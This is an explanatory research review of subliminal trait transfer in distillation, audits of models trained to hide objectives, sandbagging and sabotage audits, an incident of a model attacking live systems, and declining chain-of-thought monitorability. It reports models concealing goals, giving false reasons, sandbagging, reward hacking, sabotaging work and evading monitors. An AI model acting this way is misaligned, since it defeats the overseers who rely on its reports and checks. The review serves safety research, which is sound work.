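In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an explanation for how a language model could come to like owls by learning to write certain numbers. They suggested that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of another. In their example, making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. A teacher model that likes owls would therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to do the same would come to favour "owl".

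Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that preferences still passed to the student when they trained it only on non-entangled tokens. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might continue a list identically except for one digit. Leaving these positions out of training removed most of the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

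Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how it produces a preference. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They found the teacher's vector by subtracting the original model's average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the prompt about the animal, much as Karvonen and Marks found their directions for race and gender. They found the student's vector by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning, and it pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it express the preference without any fine-tuning, and undoing the change along that vector in the student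 removed more than half of the effect. These results show that the vector causes much of the preference.

This account also explains why some traits fail to pass. Across 16 animals, the preferences that students learned were mostly ones where adding the teacher's vector changed the original model's answers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the answers, and the students did not learn the preference. The account also suggests why shared weights matter. Adding a vector for owls changes what a model says about animals, but it also changes the numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, while a different model may reproduce them in some other way.

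### Disputes over when it happens

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this method. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

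*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, although it may still be fragile in larger models.

Tang and colleagues also challenge the view that teacher and student must share starting weights for a preference to pass between them. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that favoured the target animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and their median rise was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% passed, far more than chance would produce, but their median rise was only 0.8 points.

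Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But these probabilities cover animal names even when the text mentions no animals. When the team left the animal names out of the student's training in a related test, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model. Much of this transfer may therefore come from information about animals that a filter on the text cannot remove.

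The theorem gives a condition under which the student cannot move away from the teacher. It does not rule out transfer when that condition fails, so it is compatible with these results.

### Biases that a check of the data would miss

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health score's bias to its training target, but someone who checked the number lists would find no comparable source for the preference. Statistical checks may do better in some cases. When Tang and colleagues built random lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number, students of the Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, they acquired only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

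Another option is to examine the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, without using the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through eight new training tasks. It also presents a method that detects and blocks such transfer without making the student worse at the task.

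The evidence that models pass on prejudice is weaker than the evidence that they pass on harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls. However, *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social bias scores on the BBQ benchmark rose in all three model families trained on text from a biased teacher. The largest increases came from training on creative writing, which could have kept some trace of the bias in its wording.

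### How artificial the set-up is

Some later experiments are closer to ordinary practice than training a student on random numbers from a teacher instructed to love owls. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and two of five animal preferences passed to them strongly. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference through documents resembling normal training data instead of a direct instruction, and these teachers also passed it on.

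Training on other models' outputs is common. Blank and colleagues describe distillation as widely used in language-model development, and Tang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 as an example of smaller models learning from a larger one's probabilities. They also describe growing use of a method in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it. They found the most consistent transfer in this setting. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often get better results by starting the student from weights derived from the teacher's, which is close to the condition in the theorem. None of these papers counts how many released models were trained this way, or how often they picked up an unwanted preference.

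Repeated distillation could also matter, since a student may become the next teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of students and found that a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly over later generations but did not disappear.

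## An audit of a model with a hidden objective

In the subliminal learning experiments, the researchers knew what to look for in the student because they had chosen the teacher's preference. People who examine a new model before its release don't have that knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model.

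### A model trained to please its grader

Training from human feedback needs more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then grades the language model's answers. If its grades contain systematic errors, the language model can score higher by exploiting them.

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025) gives the example of a supposed preference among reward models for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The experiment only required the language model to learn that reward models have this preference and to act accordingly, whether or not real ones do.

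Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on invented documents that described the errors as research findings. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each one by the number of errors it exploited. For example, a soup recipe with chocolate and "2.0 onions" would score 2, because the supposed preferences included chocolate in recipes and needless decimal places. Finally, they trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest-scoring ones.

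Like Marks and colleagues, the team left five of the errors out of this second stage. The model still exploited those five more often afterward, which suggests that it had learned a general rule of giving the grader whatever the grader rewards, rather than a separate habit for each of the other errors. But the documents had already described the five errors, so the model only had to connect them with the rule. The result also depended on the training method. When the team instead fine-tuned the model on high-scoring answers, the model exploited the five errors less than it had after training on the documents.

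A stricter test used preferences that were in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. They checked whether the answer used bullet points more often than when the article about the preference attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, this difference grew by 11 percentage points in the original model, a version of Claude Haiku. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for the original model than for the Llama copy.

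### What the model said when questioned

One of the invented errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training, so concealing the objective was part of pursuing it. The team reinforced this in a last stage of training. Claude generated many attempts to get the model to reveal its objective, and the team trained the model to prefer answers that kept it hidden.

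In one conversation, a user asked the model why it had given the efficiency of photosynthesis both as a percentage and as odds, another of the rewarded habits. Before the last stage of training, the model answered that reward models are biased towards this format. After it, the model said the format was just a way of expressing probabilities "that I find helpful", an explanation a user would have no reason to doubt. Automated questioning after that stage produced almost no admissions, even when the researchers told the questioner what the objective was.

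### How the teams found the objective

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. VentureBeat reports that those three teams found the hidden objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take teams of people a few days.

The result suggests that access to the weights and the data matters, but only one team lacked it. The other three had both, so the teams' scores alone can't show which made the difference.

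The training data was an unusually direct source because the invented documents spelled out the errors, so finding one could reveal most of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) had AI agents attempt the same audit and found that searching the data by meaning was one of two kinds of tool that were key to success. But the researchers had created the documents only to plant the objective. A search would have been much less useful if the model had learned the objective from rewards alone, or from number lists like those that passed on a liking for owls.

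The other key tools were sparse autoencoders, which split the model's activations into candidate features. With these, researchers found features linked to the hidden objective that were active even on harmless questions. The researchers had an advantage here too, because the autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on the invented documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder without that advantage. They found one feature that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or quoted a country's population, and when it processed the documents about reward models. A single feature shared by these different habits suggests a common cause. However, in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor might not have recognised that it mattered. The team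 did not change the feature to see whether the habits stopped, and they do not know whether finding it would have helped identify the objective.

Questioning could also reveal the objective, without access to the model's weights, if the researchers changed the format. The model had been trained to conceal the objective in its replies as an assistant. When the researchers had it write the user's next message instead, that message sometimes described the objective. They could also give the model the start of a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour and have it continue the account.

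In the original model, the first method revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. If each sample is independent, the chance of at least one revealing sample in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, but only about 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, and would still have to recognise it among the others. Both methods essentially failed on the Llama copy after concealment training, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

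### Automated auditors

Researchers can estimate an AI agent's success rate on an audit like this because the agent can start afresh each time, whereas a person knows the answer after one attempt. Anthropic's agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this audit while developing the agent, so the rates may not apply to other models.

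In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured detection across a wider set of models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then gave the model weaker or stronger training to conceal it.

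An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. All the agents could chat with the model, and most had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated questioner | 30.9% |
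| Choosing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these three methods did no better than chat alone. In two thirds of their runs, agents that could use plain text completion never tried it.

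Tools that read or changed activations did less well than in the original audit. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger concealment training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in one case, where the agent had to detect scepticism about AI regulation. There, the autoencoder pointed to features for regulation and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using the autoencoder, and 15 using plain text completion with a helper.

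The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions.

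One planted behaviour resembles the biases in the hiring tests. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat alone, and none of the activation tools helped. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic, and this led the agent to compare how the model treated employees of different companies. On models with weaker concealment training, the agent then identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

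### Benign models that look suspicious

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a normal model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute that did include normal models. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. One team trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three benign models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

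A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. Most of the errors came from reading transcripts and trying different prompts, because the distracting habits looked suspicious. Probes for deception identified one sandbagging model, but the habits caused false alarms in the probes too.

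In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the team could train the models. Training on one correct example of the test task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved a benign model too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Developers could therefore use it to remove sandbagging even when they cannot tell which models are sandbagging.

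*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two benign versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

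These sabotaging models were much easier to catch because the team had not trained them to hide anything. Two benign models are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its roughly 2,100 transcripts included clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these had little effect on the average scores because even the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The researcher found the examples by reading the transcripts with the most concerning scores.

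### An audit of released models

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that it believed this.

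The investigators then showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for about 1% during the incident. The investigators also reran the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued its attack about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated that the target was live on the public internet. The chain of thought was therefore a poor guide to what determined the model's actions.

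Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools, one that describes them in paragraphs and another that measures how closely they match individual words. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Because the first tool can invent details and the second returns only single words, Anthropic relied more on the chain of thought and follow-up questions, although these have problems too.

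No one had planted this behaviour, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. But Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning of misconduct this severe from its audits before release. Those audits had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### Planted objectives and ones that arise in training

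A planted objective may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a problem that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their results support this concern, since models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

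A hidden objective that researchers plant in a model could be harder to find than one that arises on its own, because they train the model to withstand an audit. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, which left no written reasoning for an auditor to read. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, though it might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

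The closest natural comparison is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Anthropic studied its effects in November 2025 by training a model on coding tasks used in the development of Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although no one had trained it to do so.

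Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, did this on a larger scale. They trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The earlier version never made an unauthorised attack. The researchers did not plant the objective, but they chose tasks that rewarded cheating.

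The model's chain of thought openly expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader while it did these things, so its reasoning was less obscure than that of the model Marks and colleagues had trained to conceal its objective. But the model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave. One of the researchers writes that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model is misaligned. An auditor would first have to create a situation that brings out the misbehaviour, much as the agent in AuditBench had to claim to work at Anthropic.

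Milder forms of the same tendency appear without such an experiment. OpenAI reports that at some stage of their training, several leading models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward, without special prompting. Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent security incidents. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause.

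## Whether reasoning becomes more obscure or more biased as models grow more capable

Most of the experiments on hints, hiring and hidden objectives examined a few models at one point in time, so they provide little evidence about trends. Comparing models of different strength is also difficult, because a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in several ways. These may include its size, architecture and amount of reinforcement learning, any of which could make its reasoning harder to follow.

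Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction.

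In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared this loss with a general index of capability. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, so most of the difference in their capabilities must come from later training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is less capable than o1 and o3. Improving capability through reinforcement learning could affect obscurity differently from improving it through pretraining. Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought, while better pretraining improves what a model can do before it writes anything.

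### Why a stronger model can write less

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A stronger model can fit more of the work into its layers, so problems that once required written steps no longer do. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing the intermediate results. A stronger model may still write out its steps for such problems, but its answer no longer depends on them.

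Lanham and colleagues found early evidence in 2023 that larger models can depend less on the reasoning they write out. They asked models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought, and counted how often the answer changed. On most tasks, the answer changed most often in a mid-sized model, with 13 billion parameters, and less often in larger ones. On invented addition problems, it changed less often as models grew and more often as the sums got harder.

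This evidence concerns a model's capability relative to the task. A large model that finds a question easy will give the right answer with or without a chain of thought, but it may still need one for a harder question. The models studied also predate the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length.

### Longer chains and the monitorability tax

Two years later, results from reasoning models were more encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some change the prompt and test whether a monitor, usually another language model, can find the cause of the changed behaviour in the chain of thought. Others test whether the monitor can identify which of a problem's few possible solutions the model used, or predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding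 task.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the code for the metric, called g-mean². In its basic form it multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases detected × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and correctly clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates means that a monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no honest work. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

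OpenAI found that monitors did far better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability rose in the early steps of two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability. Monitorability also varied between tests, and was very low on one about whether a model reasons its way to flattering the user.

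The same research separated size from capability more carefully than Lanham and colleagues could. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. This allowed it to compare a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length and solved a similar share of problems. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation to run and was sometimes slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax.

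The comparison suggests that size reduces monitorability when capability stays the same, because a larger model can do more of its reasoning in its activations. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The capability tests covered only maths, science and coding, so the extra compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one may differ for other work.

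### Two indirect measures

Tests that look for signs of misbehaviour are less useful when a model rarely misbehaves, because there is little for the monitor to detect. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI used two indirect measures instead. One is no-CoT capability, which is how well a model performs when it can't write a chain of thought (CoT). The other is CoT controllability, which is how well it can change the content or style of its chain of thought on request. A model that scores high on both could in principle do a harmful task without writing anything that reveals it.

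An earlier study of controllability had given reassuring results. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models and reported that none followed instructions about its chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off with size. Control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with more time to think. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold. The article also gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's maximum. OpenAI's researchers did not know why control was so low.

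OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. It found that lower base-model perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chains of thought.

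The result for reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, which found that such training reduced control. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Learning to solve maths problems may make a model less responsive to instructions about its reasoning style, while training that rewards careful instruction-following may also improve how well it follows instructions about its chain of thought. Neither explanation has direct support, but the conflicting results show that more reinforcement learning does not always affect monitorability in the same way.

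Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when allowed to. The ability to change a chain of thought also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. The prediction about future models therefore rests on two abilities that would make monitoring harder, not on a measured failure of monitoring at each step.

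The link between perplexity and silent reasoning has support from outside the company. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated across models. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretrained models can reason more internally without necessarily showing it in the text. A correlation across released models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because models that predict better also tend to be newer and larger. Still, the link is plausible, since silent reasoning has to happen in the layers that pretraining improves.

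It also fits the timing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI's mostly favourable results of December 2025 therefore came from a period when its models were improving mainly through later training. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement.

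### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

The clearest reported decline in monitorability came with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates the model separately under ordinary conditions and when it has a reason to hide its reasoning. As quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card reports that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models in OpenAI's standard tests, meaning that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. These tests measure monitorability directly, so the result doesn't depend on the proxies.

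The proxies moved the same way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks that asked models to change their chains of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Models' control over their chain of thought rose steeply over a short period within one company, but the pattern across companies is less consistent. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when Google released it. If capability alone determined control, newer and stronger models would have overtaken it.

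OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but he says monitors with access to both the chain of thought and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

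Giving a monitor the chain of thought as well as the record of actions doesn't always help. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to drop a correct suspicion, but OpenAI's card gives neither an explanation for the result nor the number of records. The institute also says models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

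A model can become harder to monitor while behaving better. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, says models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Kaplan's misalignment scores for Anthropic's models, where lower is better, also improve with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

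These gains are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. Exame reports that six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of attempts at real coding work. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, researchers need its chain of thought to find that out, and they would lose this evidence if the model stopped writing down its suspicion.

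### The dispute over recurrent depth

Among the architectural changes that could increase silent reasoning is recurrent depth. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. It repeatedly updates its activations h with the same block of layers R, while keeping the encoded input e available:

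h_(t+1) = R(h_t, e)

Running more loops improved the model's results on reasoning problems without making it larger or having it write more text. draganover cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and argues that such designs improve what models can do without a chain of thought by more than better perplexity alone would. According to OpenAI's November study, some architectural changes do have this effect.

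The case against recurrent depth is that it moves reasoning out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from several AI companies and research organisations, describes readable reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight. It warns that models able to reason in their activations might no longer need to put their thoughts into words. A developer could also add loops gradually, with each increase improving performance a little and no single one appearing to make monitoring useless.

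Geiping and colleagues argue that looping needs no special training examples of written reasoning, works with less text in memory, and may capture kinds of reasoning that words express poorly. Looping also adds only a limited amount of silent work. Suppose an ordinary model has 60 layers, and a looped version runs the middle 40 four times. The looped version performs 20 + 160 = 180 layer steps per token instead of 60. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning performs 60,000 layer steps in sequence, so a few loops can't replace a long chain of thought on a problem that needs one.

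Researchers could also examine the loops. Geiping and colleagues found that the activations sometimes followed regular paths, such as orbits, from one loop to the next. This suggests some structure to study, but an orbit is much harder for an overseer to interpret than a sentence. The limit on silent work also gives little protection against an influence that needs few steps, such as that of a name on a résumé. On present evidence, looping makes short and moderately long reasoning more obscure and leaves very long reasoning dependent on text.

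### Training that hides reasoning and training that exposes it

Monitorability can change for reasons other than greater capability. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng, gives a controlled example. Google's researchers analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reward could depend on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by a relative 61%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the chain of thought, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

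The amount of such pressure matters. OpenAI's accidental grading of some models' chains of thought did not clearly reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI saw monitorability rise early in its reinforcement learning runs, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) later described a similar gain as a by-product of training on problems with automatically checkable answers. Such gains may not last, because the training doesn't reward monitorability itself.

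Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore rewarded monitorability directly. They didn't train the model to satisfy a monitor, because it might learn to satisfy that monitor in particular. Instead they rewarded chains of thought that carry information about the output. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to z_n, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z with output o is:

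r = (1/|o|) [log P(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o | x, z_k))]

The length of the output is |o|. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the other chains. Suppose there are two chains, and the output is the single token "approve", which has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "approve" were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be 0, and an observer would learn nothing about the decision from reading either chain.

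A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code between its chains and its outputs. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. They also focused training on the least informative chains, since a high average could hide a few opaque ones.

Compression trains a model to reason in fewer tokens, which makes it cheaper to run, but it can also make the reasoning less complete and readable. One experiment compressed the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and used new training to repair some of the damage. Another language model rated each chain of reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On GPQA's science questions, compression lowered the average rating from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss, raising the average to about 3.66, but gave up roughly a fifth of the tokens that compression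 had saved. On competition maths problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and gave up more than a quarter of the savings.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the team had trained to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. The results were:

| Training | Tasks with cheating | Tasks solved properly | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
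| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of tasks to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, not from the monitor catching it more often. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues distinguish these two ways of reducing undetected cheating, and their objective doesn't favour either.

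In models that nobody had deliberately degraded, the training also improved predictions of unsafe behaviour and made the answer depend on more of the written steps. These results show that greater capability does not make reasoning less readable under every kind of training. But the researchers have not shown that their method would restore what GPT-6 Astra lost, and a company that competes on speed and price has a reason to avoid longer chains of thought.

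### Image classifiers and human visual strategies

Image classifiers write no chain of thought, so researchers have compared the parts of a picture that classifiers use with the parts that people use. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, 2022) did this for 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had maps of the regions that mattered to people recognising an object, and they made similar maps for each network by measuring how its output responded to each pixel. They then calculated how closely the human and network maps agreed in how they ranked the pixels by importance.

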